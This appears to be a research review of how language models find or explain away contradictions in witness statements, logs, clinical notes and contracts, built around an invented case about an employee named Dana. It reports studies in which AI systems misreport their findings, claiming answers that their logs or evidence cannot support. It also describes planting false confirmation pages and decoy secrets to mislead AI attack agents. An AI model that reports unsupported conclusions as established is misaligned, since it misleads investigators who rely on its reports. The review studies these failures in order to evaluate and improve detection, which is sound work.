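The detector flagged 53% of the stories produced by GPT-4o-mini, the worst model at retelling. In one summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dragon in the middle of a year-long sleep chases a prince. The summary leaves out the original's explanation that the dragon's brothers woke him.

Most of the flags on the originals may be false alarms. On the benchmark, the same detector wrongly flagged about 15% of the short stories that had no flaw and 31% of the long ones, which nearly matches the rates for the originals. The increase for summaries is probably real, since the summaries were presumably shorter than the originals and the detector raises fewer false alarms on short texts. The evidence on retellings is weaker. One flag was for a horse that still talks in the modern version without surprising anyone,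 which some readers would accept as fantasy.

Newer models make few detectable mistakes when they write stories from scratch. Using the o4-mini checker, Li and colleagues found about one error per 88,000 words in GPT-5's stories and one per 19,000 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker missed many planted errors. Condensing someone else's account is also a different task, because the model has to decide which details it can safely drop.

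An investigator who gives a model summaries of interviews instead of transcripts could therefore see contradictions that are not in what the witnesses said. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, describes how defence lawyers could attack a witness's credibility in court if the witness's generated statement differs markedly from their testimony in person.

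### Cross-examination in detective games

Yuan, He and colleagues (2025), in *TURNABOUTLLM*, tested models on testimony written to be false. They took 306 puzzles from the detective games *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*, in which the player must find the statement and the piece of evidence that contradict each other. In one puzzle, the victim died from a single blow, but a witness insists that the killer hit her twice. In another, someone has written the defendant's name in blood as "Maggie", but she spells it "Maggey".

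The paper gives an average of 200 possible pairs per puzzle, although its averages of 21 items of evidence and 5.7 statements suggest about 120. Either way, random guesses would rarely succeed. With a short prompt describing the characters and evidence, DeepSeek-R1 solved 45.7% of the puzzles, the most of the 12 models. QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, beat every larger model except DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 did about as well.

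Accuracy fell as the number of inferential steps rose, but the number of possible pairs made no clear difference. Models generally did best when they had to count or compare numbers and worst when they had to reason about time or cause. Contradictions like the one in Dana's records depend on the order of events, so they are hard for models to find.

Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning than right ones. Models are likely to write more about hard puzzles, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the errors. In one case, however, GPT-4.1 considered a single item of evidence in 111 tokens and got the answer wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 compared several in 1,418 tokens and got it right. Telling models to think step by step helped only the smallest of the five given that instruction. The others often used the extra text to discuss one pair and didn't consider alternatives.

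Yuan and colleagues also gave some models the full transcript of the case so far, which averaged 44,000 words. Accuracy improved by about 15% for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but fell for the smaller Llama models. The improvement is surprising because the shorter prompt already contained any excerpt the puzzle required. The transcript may have helped the large models understand the case or recognise the game.

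Models may recognise the puzzles, because fans have published the solutions online and the researchers took much of their data from a fan site. To test for this, the researchers removed all descriptions of the characters and evidence, leaving only the names. Four models still solved about 15% of the puzzles. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised very little, since their reasoning showed them guessing whichever item sounded most relevant. However, the test also removed the text most likely to help a model recall the solution. A stronger test would change a detail so that a different pair conflicts, then check whether models still give the published answer.

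### Why a list of options makes the task easier

In *ORAK*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores on *Ace Attorney*. They had models play part of the first episode, with the characters renamed to make the game harder to recognise. On a scale of 0 to 100, o3-mini scored 91.7, GPT-4o 85.3 and GPT-5 59.1, while people new to the game averaged 87.8. The test consists of one short quiz and three cross-examinations. Success accounts for 70% of the score and speed for the rest, so the scores are not shares of contradictions found. GPT-5's score also varied widely over its three runs.

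The game makes the task easier by announcing when a cross-examination has begun, showing one statement at a time and listing the permitted actions, so the model only has to reply with a number. TurnaboutLLM offers less help, but it still separates the statements from the rest of the story and describes each item of evidence. The model can also assume that at least one pair conflicts, so it can choose the most suspicious pair without establishing that the two conflict, and it can't raise a false alarm about a truthful witness.

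In an open search, the model has to pick out the claims itself and decide whether any of them conflict. Hossain and Karmaker found this much harder than judging prepared pairs. But a model choosing from a list of options still has to make inferences. The *Ace Attorney* episode in Orak introduces the game to new players, whereas TurnaboutLLM includes puzzles that take up to ten steps to solve.

Two other detective benchmarks, True Detective and WHODUNIT (both reviewed in *Watson & Holmes*, 2026), test whether a model can name the culprit. A model can do that without noticing which statement is false.

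### What a real witness changes

Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025) come closer to real testimony in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*. They had people and language models rate questions and answers from courtroom cross-examinations, and measured consistency, among other things. Rating one exchange at a time is much easier to organise than searching a whole case file, but it doesn't show whether a model would find two conflicting answers given hours apart.

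In the tests on stories and games, the model is also told to look for a flaw, and in TurnaboutLLM the task makes clear that there is one. An investigator may ask only for a summary of what a witness said. In the tax study, a similar difference in the request determined whether most contradictions were found.

The flaws in these tests are also meant to be found. A game designer wants players to catch the false witness eventually, and Ahuja and colleagues discarded any planted error that GPT-4o or most of the annotators didn't accept. In real testimony, a contradiction may be an honest slip of memory, and agreement between witnesses may mean little. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* notes that statements from several police officers at the same scene are often formulaic and similar.

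A witness who intends to deceive has reason to avoid contradictions. Someone who knows what evidence exists can build a story around it, or keep the times too vague for any record to contradict. Suppose Dana did copy the file and knows about all three records. She could say that she left at 18:02 and that a colleague had her password. If the workstation log identifies people only by their login, her story fits the door record, the log and the guard's report, so a search for contradictions among them would find none. The investigator would need other evidence, such as camera footage, to show that her story was false.

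## Is a forged record with a small inconsistency flagged or explained away?

There is little direct evidence on this question. In the closest experiments, researchers planted false clues for AI agents that break into computer systems, withheld part of a log, or asked models to reconcile two conflicting sentences. None of the researchers gave a model a case file containing a forged record and asked what had happened. The results suggest that models often fill a gap with a plausible guess, and that the strongest models can explain away about 60% of short contradictions when told to. Flagging every inconsistency would not reliably expose forgeries, because honest records also contain inconsistencies.

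### False clues for security agents

Security agents read material that an opponent may have written, so researchers have begun to test them with false evidence. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a small website and recover a hidden string called the flag. It tested agents on each challenge with and without one misleading item added to the site. The true solution worked in both versions.

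Some of the added items direct the agent to a particular page, so they work partly as instructions and are a weak test of how it treats forged evidence. The items most like a forged record are messages or badges that make a wrong result look confirmed. On one challenge, a false confirmation page cut DeepSeek-V4 Flash's successes from five out of five to two, though with only five attempts in each condition, the drop could be partly chance. On another challenge, Gemma-4 31B still succeeded every time but needed about 49 steps instead of 10.

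These agents could submit a flag to a service that checked whether it was right, so an agent that believed a false confirmation could discover the mistake and carry on. An investigator reading an old case file has no such check. Golinelli and colleagues did not measure whether the agents believed the false items, although the transcripts they read suggest that agents running on Gemma and DeepSeek often recognised the deception. They say that a forged log entry marking an attack as "remediated" could end an investigation early, but they did not test one.

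In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) placed fake secrets on websites and let ARTEX, an automated attack framework, try to break in. ARTEX had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them. In 37 of 110 valid runs, it recorded finding a planted secret. It questioned the secret in seven of those runs and reported it as genuine in the other 30.

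ARTEX found suspicious items by checking for consistency. It judged one page untrustworthy because the page returned the same secret for every request and reported success even for one that should have failed. But after rejecting one item, ARTEX did not always question others from the same source. In one run, it concluded that a leaked password was a decoy because the password did not work, then reported a planted key from the same file as real. In all, ten reports described some item as a decoy or trap, and five of those still presented a planted secret as genuine.

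Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against similar defences. That may mean a stronger model is harder to fool, but Opus 4.8 was also asked to note any decoys, and Roh and colleagues collected its answers differently.

They compare the five inconsistent reports with a finding in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) that agents keep acting on false evidence even when they identify the trap. Honeyquest began as a questionnaire for human security testers. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes how the respondent reads a fixed report on a network that contains both real and deceptive items, and is scored on which ones they choose to pursue. An attacker may reasonably try something it suspects is a trap, since it loses little if the suspicion is right. Pursuing a suspected fake is therefore weaker evidence of being fooled than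 reporting one as genuine. Pursuing one does still resemble the behaviour of agents that mention a conflict in their reasoning and then repeat the error to the user.

### Reconstructing events when records are missing

Studies of model-assisted forensics are closer to an investigator's work, but the three below tested models on incomplete or untidy records. None describes an input that the researchers deliberately made to contradict another.

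Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, had GPT-4 extract names, times, searches and other items from the databases of a suspect's phone from a forensics competition. Of the 42 items extracted, 40 were correct. The researchers then linked items, for example an email address to an app, and 68 of the 72 links were correct. One of the wrong links connected an email address to Twitter, although no log did.

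GPT-4 was instructed to refine each value by "correcting inconsistencies", which in practice mostly meant cleaning up garbled text, such as stray characters around an email address. Applied to a forged record, the same instruction could destroy evidence, because a malformed value or an odd time may be the only sign of tampering. The study's measures would probably not reveal this. Khatiwala and colleagues report a perfect score for "contextual consistency", but they calculated it from the 40 correct items and left out the two wrong ones.

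*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how models fill a gap. The researchers used logs of AI agents carrying out simulated banking tasks. In one case, an agent reads a bill, pays the account named on it, and cites "in-3" as the basis for the payment. A separate lookup table shows that "in-3" refers to the bill. The researchers asked two models which earlier record the agent had cited, with and without the lookup table. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could establish the answer without it, so the right response was that the evidence was insufficient. The results table shows what the models did in those 28 cases.

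| Model, without the linking table | Said the evidence was insufficient | Gave an unsupported answer | Unsupported answers that were in fact correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 21 | 12 |

In all 64 cases, Claude correctly found the records that contained the account number or other value in question. Its errors came from treating a likely connection as an established one. When the researchers supplied the linking table, Claude gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 21. A simple matching program handled all 64 cases correctly, with and without the table.

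Most of Claude's guesses were right because the record with the matching value was usually the one the agent had cited. A forger could exploit this habit by planting a record where a reader would expect the missing link. Yun and colleagues did not test this, since they withheld links and renamed identifiers but never falsified a link. They also ran both models without step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning might have made the models more careful.

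Real security logs also have gaps, sometimes because the attacker has erased entries. For *SHERAGENT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security team of a large internet company, whose investigators trace each alert back through the logs to find out how the attacker got in. The team already used a language-model system for this. The researchers selected 25 cases in which the logs could not support an answer but the system had claimed to find one. When they ran it three more times on these cases, it claimed to find an answer in 22, 18 and 17 of them. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary cases, because the researchers chose cases the system had already got wrong.

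The researchers' own system, SherAgent, claimed success in only two or three of the 25. It also found the correct entry point in 92.2% of 175 solvable attempts per run, against 61.1% for the existing system, so it was not simply giving up more often. Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the difference came from the procedure around it. SherAgent has to meet written conditions before it can declare a case solved. When it assumes a link to bridge a gap in the logs, it labels the link a "potential correlation" and checks it later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write misleading text into the logs and suggest checking such text against the rest of the attack path, but they did not test that defence.

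### How an explanation removes a contradiction

When a model explains away a contradiction, it adds something that no record contains, just as it does when it fills a gap. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tests how well models can explain away contradictions on purpose. Its opening example pairs "Cassie hates coffee" with "She buys coffee everyday", which are compatible if Cassie's job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues.

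The researchers gave 13 models pairs of short texts, a premise $p$ and a hypothesis $h$, and asked for a one-sentence explanation $e$ that reconciled them. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the results. An explanation had to pass two tests:

- It is effective if $p$ and $e$ together make $h$ most likely true.
- It is coherent if $e$ does not contradict $p$.

An explanation succeeds if it passes both. The scores cover 195 pairs that the judge originally called contradictory. The first three columns of figures are for models that reasoned before answering.

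| Model | Coherent | Effective | Successful | Successful without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 79% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% | 70% | 62% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 77% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 71% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82% | 64% | 51% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81% | 62% | 47% | 46% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81% | 58% | 47% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
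| Qwen3.5 4B | 74% | 57% | 41% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 66% | 58% | 33% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85% | 38% | 31% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 82% | 31% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 73% | 22% | 16% | 11% |

The prompt told the models to find a reconciliation, so these scores measure how well they can explain away a contradiction, not how often they would do so if the user had only asked what happened. Some of the pairs were also fairly easy to reconcile. The researchers chose material that people disagree about, and in the set they started from, an average of 62% of annotators had called a pair contradictory. The more annotators called a pair contradictory, the less likely the models were to explain the contradiction away.

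The judge is imperfect too. Two of the researchers assessed 104 of the explanations and agreed with each other on 76% of them. Where they agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 82% of the time. But it rarely accepted explanations that sounded relevant and reconciled nothing, passing 2% of those written by a model and 6% of those written by people.

Neither test checks whether any evidence supports the explanation. Chan and colleagues left this out on purpose because they see their task as the first of two steps, in which a reasoner proposes explanations before checking which is best. This approach is sensible, but in an investigation a model might stop after the first step and write its proposed explanation into the account as fact.

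The researchers also used the task to train a small model, Qwen3.5 2B. An effective explanation earned a full point if it followed from the premise and half a point if it was merely compatible with it. After training, the model's accuracy on a set of murder mysteries rose from 38% to between 41% and 43%, depending on the training settings. The researchers did not check whether the model had also become less likely to point out contradictions, which would matter to anyone who wanted to train an investigative assistant this way.

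Two of Dana's records show how easily an explanation can pass both tests. The door record shows her leaving at 18:02, and the workstation log shows her at the keyboard at 18:20. The explanation that she returned unrecorded and sat down at her desk is effective because it accounts for the log entry, and coherent because she could still have left at 18:02.

If the premise also includes the guard's report, the explanation should fail the coherence test, since the guard states that Dana did not re-enter until 08:55. Changing the explanation to "she slipped back in without the guard noticing" makes it coherent again, because it treats the guard's statement about what Dana did as a statement about what the guard saw. But this version requires that there was a way in that left no door record and that the guard was wrong to rule out Dana's return. Nothing in the file supports either assumption.

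An explanation can be no more probable than the assumptions it needs, however smoothly it reads. Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone looked at the records there was a 1% chance that Dana would return unseen that evening, a 2% chance that someone else would use her login, and a 2% chance that the door system would record the wrong time. Suppose also that each was equally likely to produce these three records, and that exactly one of them happened. The unseen return then has a 20% chance of being what happened and the other two have 40% each, so a model that wrote only about the unseen return would have picked the least likely of the three explanations.

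The possibility of an unseen return is still worth mentioning if the model labels it as an assumption and names evidence that could confirm it, such as footage from a side-entrance camera.

### What a contradiction says about forgery

A model that doesn't explain a conflict away could wrongly accuse someone of forgery, because honest records often conflict with the facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinical notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations they describe. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how someone understood or treated the patient. The notes averaged 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

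Most of these discrepancies are not contradictions, however. The table adds up the material ones from both collections.

| Kind of discrepancy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The note leaves out a fact | 495 | 56% |
| The note contains an error | 196 | 22% |
| Nothing in the transcript supports the statement | 102 | 12% |
| The note turns an uncertain statement into a definite one | 93 | 10% |

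A note can omit a fact without stating anything false, so the errors are the clearest contradictions. There were about two per note on average. A single model audited the notes using a strict standard, and the notes in one collection were brief by design, which increased the number of omissions. The patients were actors or simulated, so the rates in real clinics may differ. The clinicians had no reason to falsify anything, but their notes still disagreed with what had been said.

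An entry that looks invented may not have been forged. Fox and colleagues tested three commercial products that listen to consultations and write the notes. Two of them described a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls. An investigator who found such a note might well suspect the doctor of fraud.

How much an inconsistency should raise suspicion depends on how common inconsistencies are in forged and in honest records. Take an invented example in which 5% of records are forged, and 60% of forged records and 30% of honest ones contain an inconsistency. Of 1,000 records, 50 are forged and 30 of those contain an inconsistency. So do 285 of the 950 honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a record with an inconsistency is forged is

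$$\frac{0.05\times 0.60}{0.05\times 0.60+0.95\times 0.30}=\frac{30}{315}\approx 9.5\%$$

The inconsistency nearly doubles the chance that a record is forged, but more than nine in ten records with one are still genuine. In the next table, the share of forged records stays at 5% and the other two assumptions change.

| Assumption | Forged records with an inconsistency | Honest records with an inconsistency | Chance of forgery if there is one | Chance of forgery if there is none |
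|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Honest records rarely have this flaw | 60% | 3% | 51% | 2.1% |
| Careful forger | 10% | 30% | 1.7% | 6.3% |

The second row shows why the kind of inconsistency matters. A wrong date is weak evidence of forgery if clerks often mistype dates, while a flaw that honest record-keeping almost never produces is much stronger evidence. In the third row, the forger checks the work more carefully than an honest clerk would, so an inconsistency is a sign that the record is genuine. A model would need some information about how people keep a particular kind of record to determine which row applies.

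Forgers who alter an existing record may find it hard to be that careful, because the same fact can appear in several places. Fox and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove facts from clinical notes. About a third of the facts they looked for appeared more than once. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 of the resulting notes passed their checks. In most of the others, some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

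In one study, researchers gave altered medical notes and the matching transcripts to eight versions of a language-model checker and tested whether each rated the altered note lower than the original. On a scale where guessing gives 0.50, the checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the edit had added or changed something, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it had removed something. None of the methods in the study flagged one note in which the doctor's conclusion still relied on a finding that the researchers had deleted from the examination section.

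That note is a doctored record with a small internal flaw, so it is closer to a forged record than anything in the forensic studies. But the checkers were assessing a note against a transcript, not trying to work out what had happened to the patient, and they had no reason to suspect tampering.

A contradiction also doesn't identify the forged record. Someone who wanted to frame Dana could have altered the workstation log, or Dana could have altered the door record to give herself an alibi. Either forgery would leave the same three conflicting records. If a forger planted two records that agreed with each other, a model that sided with the majority would reject the genuine one. This is a real risk because models tend to follow repeated statements.

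Only outside evidence can expose forged records that agree with all the others. This would be true of the cover story that Dana could build around the three records. In the clinical study, a note could still read well after the researchers had removed every trace of a fact, and only the transcript showed that anything was missing. The most useful outside record for an investigator is one that the forger could not alter or did not know about.

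## Which methods raise detection and reporting, and at what cost?

Models catch more contradictions when a method makes them compare the right passages, and they report fewer unsupported conclusions when a separate program controls what they may report. These methods usually require extra calls to the model, produce more false flags or work on only one kind of document. Most tests use contradictions that researchers planted or constructed, and none uses records that someone forged to mislead an investigator.

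### Asking the model again

The simplest methods change only the prompts. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* introduces one called redact-and-retry:

1. The model reads a document, decides whether it contradicts itself and quotes the conflicting sentences.
2. If the model finds a contradiction, a program deletes the quoted sentences and the model reads what is left.
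3. The program repeats this until the model finds nothing more.
4. A final call gives the model all the quoted sentences and asks which ones are inconsistent. It must keep at least one.

The researchers tested this method on ContraDoc, the collection of short documents, each with one altered sentence. They also tested two older methods, majority voting over several answers and self-review, in which the model reconsiders its first answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

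| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | Altered sentence quoted | Average sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry without the final call | 76.3% | 39.9% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry with the final call | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 2.3 |
| Majority vote | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% | 3.0 |
| Self-review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% | 2.1 |

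Redact-and-retry can't change the first two columns, because the verdict always comes from the first call. If that call wrongly passes a document, the method doesn't check it again. The full method quoted the altered sentence 3.5 percentage points more often than a single prompt did, but it needed about four extra calls per flagged document. Self-review needed one extra call and removed nearly two-thirds of the false flags, but it also removed some correct ones. With Llama 3.2 90B it removed most of the correct flags, reducing the share of contradictory documents flagged from 61.6% to 26.7%.

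The final call can also discard correctly quoted sentences. The researchers joined pairs of contradictory documents so that each new document contained two altered sentences. GPT-4o quoted both in none of the documents with a single prompt and in 35.1% with redact-and-retry, but the final call cut this to 5.4%. The printed prompt for that call includes only the quoted sentences, so the model can't compare a sentence with the passage it contradicts unless it quoted that passage too.

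Deleting sentences could also hide a contradiction that depends on three statements. If a model first quoted Dana's door record for an unrelated reason, the program would delete it, and the two remaining records would be consistent with each other.

### Training a model to cover the whole document

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, noticed that small models reasoning step by step often gave different verdicts on the same document. The models tended to consider different sentences on each attempt. The researchers therefore trained models to take more of the document into account.

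They had one model plant contradictions in stories and synthetic documents, and a stronger one write out its reasoning about the results. The small models first learned to imitate that reasoning. They then practised on 2,000 documents with a reward made of three parts:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+\frac{\text{sentences mentioned in the reasoning}}{\text{sentences in the document}}+R_{\text{accuracy}}$$

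The format part is 1 if the response has the right layout and 0 otherwise. On a contradictory document, the accuracy part is 2 for a correct verdict that names all the right sentences, −1 for a correct verdict with the wrong sentences, and 0 for missing the contradiction. On a consistent document, it is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a false flag.

On ContraDoc, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38.5% to 51.1% when it had to find the altered sentence as well as give a verdict. Most of the gain came from fewer mistaken reports, with precision rising from 39.9% to 51.7%. The share of contradictions it located rose only from 43.2% to 45.2%. That share rose more for Qwen2.5 7B, from 29.7% to 39.0%. Llama's average response grew from 328 words to 809.

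The coverage reward made only a small difference to accuracy. Llama reached 49.6% accuracy when trained with the other two rewards alone. A model can earn the coverage reward without comparing anything, since a summary of "sentences 1–3" counts as mentioning all three.

The accuracy reward may even discourage some useful warnings, since an investigator might prefer a vague warning to none. Suppose a document has a 50% chance of containing a contradiction, and that if it does, the model has a probability $q$ of naming the right sentences. Answering "yes" has an average reward of $\tfrac12(2q-(1-q))$ and answering "no" has an average reward of $\tfrac12$, so "yes" is the better answer only if $q$ is above two-thirds.

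Chen and colleagues used the same documents as the redact-and-retry study, but different models and a different rule for matching quoted sentences, so comparing the two studies' scores doesn't show which method is better.

### A narrow detector for X-ray reports

Detectors can do much better when their designers specify in advance what to compare. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes one such detector, RAD-LINTER. An image classifier first scores a chest X-ray for nine possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs. A small language model then compares the scores with the written report. For example, it should flag a report of no fluid when the score for fluid is high.

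After training on 1,816 examples, the model flagged 97.7% of inconsistent pairs and 0.6% of consistent ones. Before training, it flagged about 85% of the inconsistent pairs but also 80% of the consistent ones. A program that used keywords and simple rules flagged 85.5% of the inconsistent pairs and 24.4% of the consistent ones.

The researchers designed the test so that the model had to use both the report and the scores. In an earlier version, they inserted errors into the reports, and a model that saw only the report still scored well. They then left the reports unaltered and paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores. Each report and each set of scores appears once in a consistent pair and once in an inconsistent one, so a model that ignored either source would be right half the time. Tests that compare altered documents with unaltered ones, such as ContraDoc, lack this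 safeguard.

RAD-LINTER may not work as well on other material. It checks a fixed list of nine findings, and each test pair contains at most one mismatch. The score for the finding in question is always clearly high or low. The correct answers come from automatic rules, some of which go beyond contradiction, such as counting a high score paired with uncertain wording as inconsistent. About three-quarters of the test groups concern two conditions. When the researchers included reports that their two labelling programs had labelled differently, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 93.4%.

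The detector also compares text with image scores, so the test doesn't show how well it would compare two texts. Dana's file doesn't list which statements to check against each other, and working that out is a large part of the task.

### Checking one claim at a time

Another approach is to split a text into short claims and check each one separately. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) applies this to conversations. A model breaks each reply into claims, then checks them against a reference document and the claims it accepted earlier in the conversation. It labels any claim it can't verify as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or an admission of not knowing.

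Splitting text into short claims can remove the information that makes them contradictory. In one example, the assistant's brother lives out of town according to one claim and in the city according to another. Both could be true if the assistant had two brothers, but the full conversation makes it clear that there is only one.

Lewis and colleagues measured the effect on 250 conversations in which a speaker contradicts an earlier statement and 250 in which nobody does. The first figure in each cell is the share of contradictions found, and the second is the false-flag rate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

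| Model | Claims without the conversation | Claims with the conversation | Whole conversation in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% / 7% | 86% / 14% | 87% / 8% |
| GPT-4o | 62% / 9% | 83% / 19% | 64% / 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% / 1% | 61% / 7% | 52% / 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53% / 22% | 78% / 30% | 75% / 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% / 0% | 31% / 15% | 94% / 88% |

Restoring the conversation helped every model find more contradictions but also led to more false flags. Splitting the text into claims did not help GPT-5, which found as many contradictions and raised fewer false flags when given the whole conversation in a single prompt. The other models benefited more from the split, and GPT-4o found 19 percentage points more contradictions with it than with a single prompt. Checking a conversation claim by claim took between ten seconds and three minutes, depending on the model.

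### Linking distant passages

In a long document, a method must bring together passages that may be many pages apart. CLAIRE, the system for finding contradictions in Wikipedia, does this by searching. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) instead maps each legal contract by linking two paragraphs if one refers to the other by number, as in "Section 3.2", or if their wording is similar enough. GPT-4.1 then receives the paragraphs and their links and looks for contradictions. Lawyers can inspect each suspected conflict next to the related clauses.

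The researchers planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. With the links, GPT-4.1 found 15 of the 20, compared with 8 from the text alone. The difference was largest in the two longest contracts, of 47 and 55 pages, where it found seven of ten instead of two. Flags that matched no planted contradiction rose from 6 to 13, though some of these could be real problems already in the contracts. Each contract cost between $0.21 and $0.82 to check.

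The test probably favours the links, because the researchers used the same kind of map to plant the contradictions. They picked the most heavily linked paragraphs and showed the generating model their neighbours. A contradiction between two paragraphs that don't refer to each other and use different words might be much harder to find this way. Someone who wanted to hide a conflicting clause could write it that way. Sante and colleagues leave deliberately misleading content to future work.

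Three lawyers who tried the system found the side-by-side comparison useful. One noticed that the system sometimes treated a rule and its exception as a contradiction. This is a serious problem for contracts, which contain many exceptions.

### Handing the logic to a solver

The methods above rely on a language model to judge whether the statements fit together. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) proposed dividing the work between a language model, which would judge small groups of claims, and a mathematical procedure, which would determine whether those judgements can all hold at once. The procedure uses a sheaf, a mathematical structure that records what is possible in each small part of a problem and how the parts overlap, so that a program can look for one overall account that agrees with all of them.

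Huntsman and colleagues tried the first step, without building the full system, on three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. They asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate each pair for consistency 100 times. Both versions sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair "the earth is flat" and "flat planets have red skies", which the researchers took as a sign of the hidden conflict. But that pair is consistent, so a perfect judge of pairs would have found nothing wrong with it. The second step requires knowing which combinations of facts each claim allows.

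A constraint solver can work with that kind of information. It is a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of conditions, or shows that there isn't one. To use it on Dana's records, a language model would first extract who was where and when. Three statements are enough:

- $o$: Dana went out at 18:02.
- $k$: Dana was at the office keyboard at 18:20.
- $r$: Dana came back in between those times.

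The door record asserts $o$, the workstation log asserts $k$, and the guard's report denies $r$. The solver also needs a rule about places, which is that nobody can go out and later be inside without coming back in. In symbols, the conditions are

$$o\;\land\; k\;\land\;\neg r\;\land\;(\neg o\lor\neg k\lor r)$$

The first three conditions make $o$ and $k$ true and $r$ false, so every option in the brackets is false and the solver reports that no history fits. The solver can also drop each record in turn, find that the other two fit together, and list the three for the user as a minimal inconsistent set. The same method works on larger sets of statements, although some of these problems take a very long time to solve.

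A related method weights each record by reliability and searches for the history that lets it keep the records with the greatest total weight. If the log had the lowest weight, the solver would discard it. The program should report the conflict along with the chosen history, because otherwise it would resolve the contradiction silently.

An extraction error can hide a contradiction. Suppose the log uses a 12-hour clock and prints 6:20 p.m. as "6:20", and the language model records this as 06:20. The extracted statements then place Dana at her desk in the morning, before she went out, and the solver correctly reports that they are consistent. The contradiction is also missed if the model treats "Dana" in one record and her staff number in another as two people. Errors can also create contradictions. If the guard meant only that Dana didn't return after her last exit of the evening, then "not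 $r$" is a stronger claim than the one he made.

The chance of an extraction error grows with the number of statements involved. If a model extracts each statement correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three of Dana's records right 86% of the time. If a contradiction depends on ten statements, it gets them all right 60% of the time. Storing the original sentence next to each extracted statement would at least let a person check the ones that matter.

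### Handling conflicts in retrieval systems

A search assistant has to check its sources quickly and cheaply, so *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the work to a small classifier. Five retrieved documents make ten pairs, and the classifier checks each pair for contradictions using numerical summaries of the text. When its confidence is below 0.7, a language model checks the pair instead.

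| Detector | Accuracy | Model cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | $34.00 |
| Classifier for every pair | 89.2% | $0 |
| Classifier, with the language model for doubtful pairs | 90.8% | $12.80 |

The combined detector costs 62% less than the language model alone but makes nearly twice as many errors. On 5,000 pairs, it saves $21.20 and makes about 215 more errors, or roughly ten cents saved per extra error. That may be acceptable for everyday searches, but in an investigation the extra errors would not be worth the saving. Because the detector works on pairs, it would also miss the contradiction in Dana's records.

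After finding a conflict, the system prefers the latest source when the documents come from different times and presents each side when they express opinions. For factual conflicts, a language model scores the sources on qualities such as authority and recency, and the system relies on the one with the best overall score. This choice matched human judgement in 82.7% of 200 cases. A forged document could score well just by looking official and recent, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

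The system also adds a note about the conflict to its answer. Removing these notes lowered the share of correct answers only slightly, from 71.4% to 70.1%, but cut the transparency rating from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A language model graded both measures, and its grades slightly favoured answers with notes. Still, the results show no sign that telling users about a conflict made the answers worse.

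*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with conflicts between a retrieved passage and what the model learned in training, rather than contradictions within the evidence. Its system, TCR, calculates three numbers and gives them to the model with the text: how closely the passage matches the question in topic, how well it matches in factual content, and how likely the model is to know the answer already. On pairs of statements made from a database, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for a plain prompt. It added 0.3% to the model's size and slowed it by about 6%.

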